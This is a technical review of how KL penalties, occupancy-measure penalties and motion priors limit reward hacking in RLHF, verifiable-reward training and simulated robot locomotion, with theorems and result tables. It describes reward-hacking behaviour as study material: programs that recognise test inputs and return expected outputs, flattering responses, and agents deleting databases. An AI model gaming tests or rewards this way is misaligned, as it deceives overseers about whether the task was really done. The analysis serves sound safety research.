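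At $\beta=0.2$ the penalty works as designed. The policy's average proxy reward is 2.9, and the penalty for its distance from the reference subtracts $0.2\times 6.6$, or about 1.3, leaving about 1.6. A policy that always gave the good answer would have only 0.9 left after the penalty.

A policy that always gives one response $y$ has a KL of $-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ from the reference. For the exploit this is $-\ln 0.001$, so shifting all the way to it adds at most 6.9 nats. This limit grows slowly as the exploit gets rarer. If the reference gives an answer once in a million times, a policy that always gives it has a KL of 13.8 nats, which at $\beta=0.02$ is a penalty of less than 0.3 units of reward.

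Any particular long text is far less likely than one in a million, but an exploit is usually a type of response, such as one that flatters the reader, that many different texts share. If the policy produces only responses of that type, in the same relative proportions as the reference, the KL is minus the logarithm of their combined probability under the reference. A trick that appears in one reference response out of a thousand therefore adds 6.9 nats, whether the responses are 50 tokens long or 5,000. By contrast, the policy behind the gymnastics summary, at about 250 nats, would lose 25 units of reward at $\beta=0.1$. The penalty strongly discourages gibberish but only weakly discourages a trick that the reference already performs now and then. How much proxy reward a policy can gain with a few nats of KL depends on how extreme the errors in the reward are.

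#### Pass-or-fail rewards

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference passes 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.2, the odds go from 1:9 to about 16:1, a pass rate of 94%. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) shows that on an idealized training path, the remaining distance from the best policy depends only on the current and target pass rates.

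All passing responses get the same factor, so their relative proportions stay as they were in the reference. Suppose one in 20 of the reference's passing programs just recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. One in 20 of the best policy's passing programs will do the same, but their share of all responses will have grown from 0.5% to 4.7%. These programs earn the same reward as honest solutions, and the penalty doesn't reduce their share of passing responses.

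### The reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for $\pi^*$ is Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the best policy is the posterior. Training with the penalty is then a form of *variational inference*, which searches the distributions a network can represent for one close to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

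In the three-answer example, the prior odds are 600 to 1 in favor of the good answer over the exploit. The evidence favors the exploit by a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ this factor is about 7, so the good answer remains much more likely. At $\beta=0.2$ it is about 22,000, so the exploit becomes much more likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as corresponding to a modest update on the evidence.

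For some rewards this reading is literal. If $r$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta=1$, then $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the reference's texts given that they are inoffensive. A reward model's score rarely has such a clear meaning. Under the formula, a mistaken score of 3 counts as strong evidence for the exploit. Raising $\beta$ discounts every score by the same factor, so it can't discount only the score we suspect is wrong.

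Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to separate two ways training can fail. The target distribution may poorly describe what people want, or the trained network may poorly approximate the target. The 97% exploit rate is a failure of the target, so a better training algorithm would only reach that rate more reliably.

They also argue that the penalty is necessary even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it among those tied for the highest score. They call this *distribution collapse*. It would be harmless for a sum with one correct answer, but a model asked for a story would tell the same one every time. Collapse also removes information about the model's uncertainty, which otherwise shows in how much its answers vary.

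The Bayesian view has been less useful for choosing $\beta$, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as other researchers found.

### How the penalty reached language models

The penalty came from *KL control*, a method in control theory in which a controller maximizes its reward while staying close to a default policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this method to networks that generate sequences. They first trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs. It tended to repeat notes, so they trained it further on a reward built from rules of music theory, with a frozen copy of the original network as the prior. They knew the rules were an incomplete description of good music and wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs.

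Excessively repeated notes fell from 63% of all notes to almost none, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far from the original network that its choice of notes was essentially random by that network's probabilities.

The same team also trained a network to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules. They noticed that it could exploit the reward by writing a single "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, and added separate penalties for both. The final model still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the original network, which already gave carbon a high probability. A KL penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that is already likely under the reference policy.

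Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to RLHF with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They gave three reasons for it:

- It rewards variety in the policy's output.
- It keeps the policy near the range of text where the reward model is valid.
- It keeps the text coherent and on topic. In one task the human raters judged only how positive a continuation was, and the team relied on the penalty for the rest.

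Without the KL penalty, the model trained on the automatic sentiment score wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" and began different continuations with the same words.

Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the team therefore set a target distance, such as 10 nats for the sentiment task, and had the program adjust $\beta$ by at most 2% per update. It raised $\beta$ when the policy was farther from the reference than the target distance and lowered it when the policy was closer.

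A bug in this project reversed the sign of the reward, but a second reversal kept the penalty pulling the model toward natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. Its output stayed fluent because the penalty preserved the form of ordinary text while the reward determined the content.

Stiennon and colleagues kept the same penalty in their work on summaries, partly to encourage exploration and keep the model from collapsing onto one kind of output. OpenAI used it again for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings were best with a penalty coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with 0 or 2.

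### Which recent recipes use it

The use of a KL penalty now varies, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training objective for DeepSeek-R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, includes a KL penalty toward a reference policy, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Many later recipes start from the same algorithm, GRPO, but remove the penalty.

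*GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a large Chinese model, describes GRPO without the KL term for training on mathematics, code and science. It gives no reason there, but it stresses how precise the rewards for such tasks are. Its formula for training search and coding agents also has no KL term. In a separate final stage, the developers dealt with some of the faults that a KL penalty might have limited, such as mixed languages and excessive repetition. They collected prompts likely to trigger these faults and penalized the faults directly.

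In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models whose developers dropped the penalty when training with rule-based rewards. Outsiders can study the Olmo case more easily than most because the models were released with their training data and intermediate versions (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Ackermann and colleagues say developers drop the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result, but that leaving it out risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as a judge.

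One of the original reasons for the penalty was to keep text within the range where the reward model is accurate. This also matters less in RLVR, because a unit test runs the same way on any program. A policy can still find programs that pass the test without solving the problem, but staying near the reference does not make the test more accurate.

Some teams drop the penalty for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, removed it because the policy and the reference together didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs. That decision isn't evidence of whether the penalty would have helped.

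Other training methods keep a KL term but measure it from a recent version of the policy. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains an agent to work on whole code repositories, penalizes divergence from the previous policy to keep each update small and training stable. Zhang proposes measuring from the version of the model that generated the training data, which is often several updates old because agents can take minutes to finish a task. This removes the need for a separate reference model.

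The Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, belong in this group. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes the objective used for Kimi K1.5 and K2. Training proceeds in rounds, and the objective in each round favors policies close to the one the round started from.

A moving anchor limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it eventually goes. Suppose each round reaches its best policy for the same reward and the same $\beta$. Every round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $n$ rounds

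$$\pi_n(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A frozen reference would give this same policy with a coefficient of $\beta/n$. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$, the exploit's probability is 0.9% after one round and 97% after five.

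## Are the two constraints mathematically the same?

A KL penalty toward a behavior prior and a KL penalty toward a reference language model are the same objective with different data. Adversarial motion priors (AMP) are a different kind of constraint because they compare motion instead of actions and limit how much reward a policy can lose by moving strangely. In both fields, it also matters whether the penalty applies to actions or to the states they lead to. The main theorem that guarantees protection against reward hacking concerns states, and it covers neither AMP nor the usual KL penalty.

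### One objective with different data

The objective that Tirumala and colleagues use for a behavior prior becomes the RLHF objective after a few changes. Tokens replace joint commands as the actions, the frozen reference policy replaces the prior, the discount factor is usually 1, and the proxy reward arrives only at the last token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) builds a training method for language models from the general form of the objective.

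Any result that follows from the general form alone therefore holds in both fields. For example, a rare exploit can abruptly come to dominate the policy's behavior as the KL coefficient falls.

The fields differ in where the reference comes from and what information it receives. Tirumala and colleagues hide the goal from their prior, so the penalty falls mostly on goal-directed behavior. A reference language model receives the whole prompt and could answer it alone, so the penalty applies to every departure from its own answers, including improvements.

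### When the code computes a different penalty

Two programs written for this objective may still train toward different policies. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines the common shortcut of estimating the KL from sampled responses, adding the estimate to the training loss and letting the software differentiate it. The shortcut ignores that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples.

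With the simplest estimate, $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise and does nothing else. Many projects use a less noisy estimate:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

Its gradient is, on average, that of the KL divergence with the reference first. Tang and Munos find this version in open-source libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. For a single choice among responses, the best policy under the reversed penalty is

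$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference gives the exploit 0.1% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the trained policy gives it 0.9% of the time under the standard penalty and 54% under the reversed one. The reversed KL averages over the reference's answers, so the exploit has a weight of only 0.001 however often the policy gives it. The policy with 54% exploits is 3.1 nats from the reference by the standard KL but only 0.8 by the reversed KL.

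A loss that handles each token separately also ignores how that token affects the divergence later in the text. Subtracting the penalty from the reward avoids this, because the training algorithm then counts later penalties when it evaluates each token.

### How AMP differs

| | KL toward a behavior prior | KL toward a reference policy | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Probabilities of joint commands | Probabilities of tokens | Pairs of successive states |
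| What it needs from the reference | A probability for any command | A probability for any token | Recorded samples |
| Information withheld from the reference | Usually the goal | None | The task and the body's location |
| Charge for behavior that the reference never shows | Infinite | Infinite | At most the full style reward |

Two policies that move a body identically get the same style reward from AMP even if they send different commands to the joints. A discriminator needs only samples, so it could in principle compare texts in the same way.

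The cap on the charge follows from the style reward under an ideal discriminator, $1-(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the share of a given movement's occurrences that come from the recordings. To compare this with a divergence, let $q$ be how often the policy makes the movement, divided by how often the recordings contain it (strictly, a ratio of probability densities). Then $\rho=1/(1+q)$, and

$$r^S=1-\Big(\frac{q}{1+q}\Big)^2.$$

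This is 0.75 at $q=1$ and approaches 0 as $q$ grows, so a policy that starts from a perfect match can lose at most 0.75 times the style reward's weight per step.

The KL and chi-squared divergences also average a function of such a ratio over the policy's own behavior. The function is $\ln q$ for KL and $q-1$ for chi-squared. The table shows the penalty from each for one occurrence of a behavior, before any weights.

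| Frequency relative to the reference ($q$) | Style reward lost | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.748 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.750 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

Once a movement is ten times as common in the policy as in the data, AMP already applies most of its maximum penalty. It penalizes vibrating legs about as much as an odd but harmless limp if the recordings contain neither. An ideal discriminator also gives the policy almost no incentive to move gradually back toward the data, since the reward for a slightly gentler vibration would still be close to zero.

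Real discriminators are smoother than this, and AMP probably depends on that smoothness. Peng and colleagues point out that a person's recorded movements may be physically impossible for the simulated character. If the character can't reproduce any recorded transition exactly, $q$ is infinite for everything it does. The KL and chi-squared divergences are then infinite too, and an ideal discriminator gives every movement a style reward of 0. In practice, the characters learned to imitate the recordings well, probably because a smooth network trained with a gradient penalty gives some reward to movements close to the recorded ones.

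### Is AMP's loss a chi-squared divergence?

Peng and colleagues state that AMP's least-squares loss minimizes the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the recordings and the policy. They credit the result to *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016), which introduced this type of loss for training image generators. Escontrela and colleagues make the same claim. If it were true, AMP would penalize movements outside the recordings extremely heavily, as in the last column of the table.

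The chi-squared result does not apply to AMP's settings. Mao and colleagues use three numbers: $a$ is the discriminator's target for generated samples, $b$ is its target for real ones, and $c$ is the discriminator score that the generator is trained to reach. They derive the result for $b-a=2$ and $b-c=1$. AMP has $a=-1$ and $b=1$, which meets the first condition. But its style reward is highest at $D=1$, so $c=1$ and $b-c=0$, which does not meet the second.

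Setting $c$ equal to $b$ is a legitimate choice. Mao and colleagues suggested it as an alternative, found that it performed about as well, and used it for their image experiments, but they didn't derive a chi-squared divergence for it.

Even where both conditions hold, the divergence isn't the one that the AMP papers name. It compares the sum of the two distributions with twice the generated one, and works out to

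$$\int\frac{(p_{\text{policy}}-p_{\text{data}})^2}{p_{\text{policy}}+p_{\text{data}}},$$

which can never exceed 2. The Pearson divergence of the policy from the data has $p_{\text{data}}$ alone in the denominator and no upper limit.

With an ideal discriminator, AMP's average style reward equals 0.75 minus

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\Big(\frac{q}{1+q}\Big)^2\Big]-\frac14.$$

This is a proper measure of difference, since it is 0 only when the two distributions match. It reaches its maximum of 0.75 when they do not overlap, so AMP pulls the policy toward the recordings with a bounded force. The mistake doesn't affect how well AMP works in practice, but it would matter to anyone applying a theorem about chi-squared divergence to AMP.

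### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Suppose a system runs for 500 steps, and at each step it may slip into a bad state that it can't leave. The chance per step is 0.01% under the reference policy and 0.5% under the trained policy. The KL between their actions is only about 0.015 nats per step, but the chance of ending up in the bad state rises from 5% to 92%.

A KL penalty on actions does detect this kind of drift when summed over the whole run. The trained policy lasts about 184 steps on average before it slips, and the KL over those steps adds up to about 2.7 nats. The summed KL is always at least as large as the KL between the two policies' distributions over final states, which here is about 2.5 nats.

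Whether 2.7 nats is enough to prevent the change depends on whether the proxy reward is given once or at every step. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalty is about 1.35. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 at the end for being in the bad state, the trained policy gains only about 0.87, which is less than the penalty. If the proxy gives 1 for every step spent there, the policy gains about 304, because the reward continues for the rest of the run while the action penalty applies only until the policy enters the bad state.

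A penalty on occupancy measures, by contrast, depends on how much time the policy spends in each state. The trained policy spends 63% of its steps in the bad state, while the reference policy spends 2.5%. The KL between these two distributions is about 1.7 nats, around 300 times the average action KL over the 500 steps.

This difference matters more in locomotion than in chat because a walking robot typically gets a reward at every step, while a chatbot usually gets one score for a finished answer.

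### A guarantee for penalties on occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that one kind of occupancy penalty limits reward hacking. Let $Z$ be the true reward minus its average under the base policy, divided by its standard deviation under that policy, and let $\tilde Z$ be the same for the proxy. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\big[\tilde Z\,Z\big]=r>0,$$

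where $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy's occupancy measure. A reward model meets this definition if it is reasonably accurate on ordinary behavior. If its mean squared error there is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, for example, $r$ is at least 0.9. The definition puts no limit on errors in places that the base policy never visits.

The theorem covers any policy that visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits, however rarely:

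$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\Big)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The right side contains the improvement in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy's occupancy measure.

The proof splits the proxy into the part that the true reward explains, $rZ$, and a leftover error, $\tilde Z-rZ$. Under the base policy, the error has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the base policy to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The error can therefore contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the rise in average proxy reward, and the rest must come from the true reward.

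Suppose $r=0.8$ and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Their bound is

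$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]^2}.$$

In the same two cases it gives 0.20 and −0.24, so it is only slightly tighter here.

The theorem uses chi-squared because a correlation barely limits the proxy's error in rare states. Suppose the base policy visits a state once in a million steps. With $r=0.8$, the proxy's error there could be as large as 600 standard deviations without lowering the correlation. A policy that spends 1% of its time in that state could gain 6 standard deviations of proxy reward from the error alone. The KL between the occupancy measures would be only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared term would be $0.6\times 10=6$, exactly enough to cancel the gain.

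The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda$ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A less reliable proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty. But developers usually can't measure $r$, because they can't measure the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so the theorem can't certify any improvement.

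### Why penalties on actions have no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties that depend on the average divergence per step between action distributions can fail to prevent a loss of true reward. For any such penalty, whether it uses KL, chi-squared or another divergence of the same family, and however it is scaled, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy beats the base policy on the penalized objective but gets less true reward.

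Their environment has four states. In two of them, the proxy and true rewards agree and actions have no effect. From the third state, the agent can move to the fourth, which it can never leave. The proxy reward is higher in the fourth state than in the third, but the true reward is lower. At each step in the third state, the base policy moves to the fourth with probability $1-\gamma$, and the hacking policy does so with twice that probability.

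If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the chance of leaving rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats per step, but the share of time spent in the fourth state rises by about a third. Cancelling the gain in proxy reward would take a KL coefficient of around 2,600, or ten times that if $\gamma$ is 0.9999. For any coefficient chosen in advance, the penalty is too small to cancel the gain in an environment with a long enough horizon.

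The proof fixes the penalty first and then picks the environment, whereas developers normally start with a task and tune the coefficient for it. So the theorem rules out a universal guarantee for action penalties, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned penalty will fail on a particular task.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in the traffic and glucose simulators described earlier and in three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. In the RLHF environment, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trains on scores from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true reward.

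They call their method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). Like AMP, it trains a discriminator alongside the policy, but it uses the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures and penalizes the policy in proportion to that ratio. They trained five runs for each penalty and coefficient. The table shows the median true reward at the best coefficient, where higher (less negative) is better. The occupancy column uses state-action pairs.

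| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as on actions | Not tested |

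Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five environments. With the right coefficient, the KL penalty on actions prevented this in every environment, but it sometimes also kept the policy from improving.

Glucose control shows this most clearly. No coefficient on the action penalty improved the patients' health over the base policy, and weak penalties made it far worse. The occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did. Almost all of this improvement came from comparing occupancy instead of actions, and very little from using chi-squared instead of KL. A KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, while a chi-squared penalty on actions reached only −74.8.

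In traffic, the KL penalty on actions achieved about 70% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, compared with about 84% for the occupancy penalty. But it worked only when its coefficient was above a sharp threshold. The result was −45.72 with a coefficient of 0.0001 and −1.33 with 0.00025. The occupancy penalty had a similar threshold.

In the pandemic simulator, the action penalty barely improved on the base policy. The best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state occupancy alone, without actions. This is still far below −2.65, so a penalty that prevents hacking can also prevent most of the possible improvement.

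The language model experiment compared only KL and chi-squared, and chi-squared did slightly better, at 16.94 against 16.81. In a separate evaluation with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons with the base policy. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them hacked its reward.

This comparison may be unfair to the standard KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues added the KL term directly to the training loss, using the less noisy estimate that Tang and Munos examine. If the software differentiated it in the usual way, these runs used the reversed KL instead, which penalizes rare exploits much less. The chi-squared loss contained the same reversed term, but it also had a term that reduces the chi-squared divergence. The traffic, glucose, pandemic and tomato results do not depend on this loss.

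Liu and colleagues are also concerned that ORPO's tuning relies on the true reward, which is unknown in a real application. All the penalties in the table were tuned this way, so the figures show what each can do with ideal tuning. Liu and colleagues instead choose the setting with the best result under the worst-case reward. In the same five environments, policies trained against that worst case generally performed better under it than ORPO's did.

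### Single replies and agents

If a chatbot gives a single reply and the whole reply counts as one action, KL, chi-squared and related divergences have the same value whether they compare actions or occupancy, as Laidlaw and colleagues show. Prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the policy has no influence on which states it visits. The occupancy of each prompt-response pair is the prompt's probability times the response's, and the prompt's probability cancels out of the ratio between two policies' occupancies.

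If each token counts as an action, the KL summed over tokens (discounted if $\gamma$ is below 1) equals the KL between the occupancy measures, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text. In locomotion, many sequences of steps lead to the same state, so the summed KL and the KL between occupancy measures generally differ.

Language-model agents interact with tools and users outside the model. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes how the state grows by one token at a time within a response, but by a whole block of tool output or user text between responses. Laidlaw and colleagues' proof assumes that each action has only one possible result, which isn't true of searching the web or messaging a user. They expect action and occupancy penalties to differ for such agents.

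When a language model uses tools, whether the two constraints are equivalent depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, a tool output has the same probability under both policies given the same preceding text. Those probabilities cancel, so the summed KL still equals the KL between occupancy measures. The equivalence no longer holds if the state is the condition of the outside world, such as the files on a server, because many different transcripts can end with the same deleted database.

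In that case, the summed KL can be much larger than the KL between outcomes, and most of it may come from wording. Suppose the reference policy deletes the database in one run out of a thousand. A policy that always deletes it, and otherwise behaves as the reference does in the runs where it deletes the database, has a KL of 6.9 nats. A harmless change in writing style that adds 0.01 nats per token adds 50 nats over 5,000 tokens, so the KL penalty would discourage the new style far more than the deletion. A penalty on the state of the server would ignore the style, but someone would have to decide which features of the server to compare.

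### Does the guarantee cover AMP?

AMP compares states and trains a discriminator, so it looks closer to ORPO than a KL penalty on tokens does. The theorem still doesn't apply to it, mainly because the style reward is capped. In the example where the base policy visits a state once in a million steps, the proxy's error could contribute 6 standard deviations. A policy that spends 1% of its time in that state would lose less than 0.01 of average style reward, before weighting. As the state became rarer, the possible error would grow without limit, but the loss of style reward would stay the same.

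The recordings also can't serve as the base policy. The theorem assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behavior. A recording of a German Shepherd contains no speed commands, so we can't determine how well a reward for following commands correlates with the true reward over that data. A policy can also match the recordings in every feature that AMP's discriminator receives and still differ completely in the things that determine its task reward. A character that can't reproduce the recorded transitions exactly also violates the condition that the policy visit only what the base policy visits.

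Replacing the style reward with an unbounded penalty, as in ORPO, would address only one of these problems, and even ORPO doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO still visited state-action pairs that the base policy never visits. They attribute this to the discriminator receiving too few updates to keep up with the policy, and such visits became much rarer when they trained it more thoroughly. AMP's discriminator could lag behind its policy in the same way.

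In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues also had to cap ORPO's penalty, the discriminator's contribution to the reward, because training otherwise crashed with numerical errors. In the pandemic simulator the cap was 0.1 per step, only slightly more than one standard deviation of the proxy reward. Tightening the cap tenfold changed the true reward only from −10.68 to −10.77. A capped penalty can therefore prevent reward hacking in some environments, even though no theorem guarantees it.

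## Has motion data stopped simulated bodies from exploiting their rewards?

In the clearest experiment, training with 4.5 seconds of recorded dog motion made a robot walk instead of vibrating across the floor, but hand-written penalties worked nearly as well. The evidence for humanoids is weaker because most of those studies measured how human the motion looked, not whether the policy was exploiting its reward.

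### A robot dog with and without dog data

Escontrela and colleagues trained an A1 robot dog under each of three rewards: the task reward alone, the task reward plus 13 hand-written style terms, and an adversarial motion priors (AMP) reward that weights the task at 0.35 and style at 0.65.

The team compared the policies' speed and *cost of transport*, which is the motors' mechanical power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. At a value of 1, the motors do as much work per meter traveled as it would take to lift the robot one meter.

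| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured speed (m/s)** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

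The vibrating policy, trained on the task reward alone, was the most accurate of the three at every speed except the lowest. The speed term of the task reward shrinks exponentially with the error. If each policy's error at 1.6 m/s stayed constant at its average, the vibrating policy would receive 99% of the maximum for this term, compared with 93% for the policy trained with hand-written terms and 92% for the one trained with AMP. Ranking the policies by this score would have put the vibrating one first, and its fault showed up only in the energy figures and on video.

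Multiplying cost of transport by speed gives a rough figure for power. By this measure, the vibrating policy's power use rose by only about 40% from the lowest speed to the highest, while the AMP policy's more than quadrupled. Most of the vibrating robot's energy apparently went into vibrating, however fast it was traveling.

The better evidence that AMP removed the exploit comes from tests on a real A1 robot, where a policy can't rely on errors in the simulated contacts. The AMP policy followed speed and turning commands and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. There is no real-world run of the vibrating policy for comparison.

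#### How much did the hand-written terms achieve?

At each of the four speeds, the hand-written penalties achieved 92% to 96% of AMP's reduction in cost of transport. AMP still used 21% to 32% less energy than the penalties did, which is a worthwhile saving, but the penalties were enough to make the robot walk instead of vibrate.

This is a strong point in favor of penalties, though the test favored them. Vibrating legs need high torques, rapid accelerations, abrupt changes of action and hard contacts, and the 13 terms penalize all of these. Motion data should have a bigger advantage on exploits nobody anticipated, but this experiment contained none.

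Escontrela and colleagues suggest that AMP saved energy because evolution has made dogs' gaits efficient. That may be part of the reason, but AMP compares only motion, and the same motion can require different amounts of energy from a robot and an animal. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, point out that human joints get some of their power from elastic tendons, which the robot lacks. They trained a humanoid robot with gravity tilted slightly forward early in training, as if it were walking downhill. This made its final gait on level ground more efficient, even when an AMP reward based on walking data was already in place, so training with the motion prior alone had not produced the most efficient gait.

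### Humanoids with human data

Three studies of humanoid robots removed some or all of the reference motion and reported what changed.

#### RuN

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RuN*, trained a Unitree G1 to walk and run at up to 2.5 m/s. They first trained a network on 400 sequences of human walking and running to predict the next pose for a given speed command. They then froze this motion generator and trained a policy that adds a correction to its output:

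$$q_{\text{target}}=q_{\text{ref}}+a_{\text{res}}$$

Here $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the pose from the generator, $a_{\text{res}}$ is the policy's correction, and $q_{\text{target}}$ is the pose the motors drive the body toward. The policy also gets a reward for staying close to the generator's poses.

The table shows results for versions of the system with parts removed and for two policies trained by other methods. The middle column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of the robot's motion differ from those of recorded human motion.

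| Policy | Distance from human motion (FID) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.88 | 0.287 |
| Without the motion generator | 2.66 | 0.276 |
| Without the reward for matching joint positions | 4.06 | 0.292 |
| Without the task reward | 0.95 | 1.687 |
| AMP | 2.82 | 0.290 |
| Humanoid-Gym (no motion data) | 3.87 | 0.273 |

Without the generator, the speed error fell by 4% and the distance from human motion (FID) tripled. Li and colleagues write that the policy "over-optimizes for the task". As with the robot dog, tracking improved slightly and movement became much stranger. But FID measures resemblance to human motion, so a policy trained to resemble people has an advantage on it. An unusual gait also isn't necessarily an exploit, and the team doesn't report energy use or contact forces for these policies.

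This test also may not have removed all the human data. The team says that the version without the generator kept the full reward function, which normally includes a reward for matching the generator's poses. They don't explain what that reward measured once the generator was gone.

The version in the third row still had the generator but no longer got a reward for matching its joint positions, and it ended up further from human motion than the version with no generator. The policy can add corrections of any size, so the generator's poses constrain it only if departing from them lowers its reward. Bae and colleagues found much the same with decoders that accept unlimited corrections.

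#### PRIOR

In *PRIOR*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid, the ZERITH Z1, to cross stairs and boxes using a depth camera. A gait generator blends recorded human walking cycles to suit the commanded speed, and the policy earns a small reward for following the blended gait.

The policies with and without this reference gait both crossed every type of terrain in every trial. The one without it reached a slightly higher average difficulty during training (5.77 against 5.75). But according to Han and colleagues, policies without the reference tend to exploit unstable or high-frequency oscillating motions to cross the terrain. This is the closest humanoid parallel to the vibrating dog, and again the measure of success did not reveal the problem.

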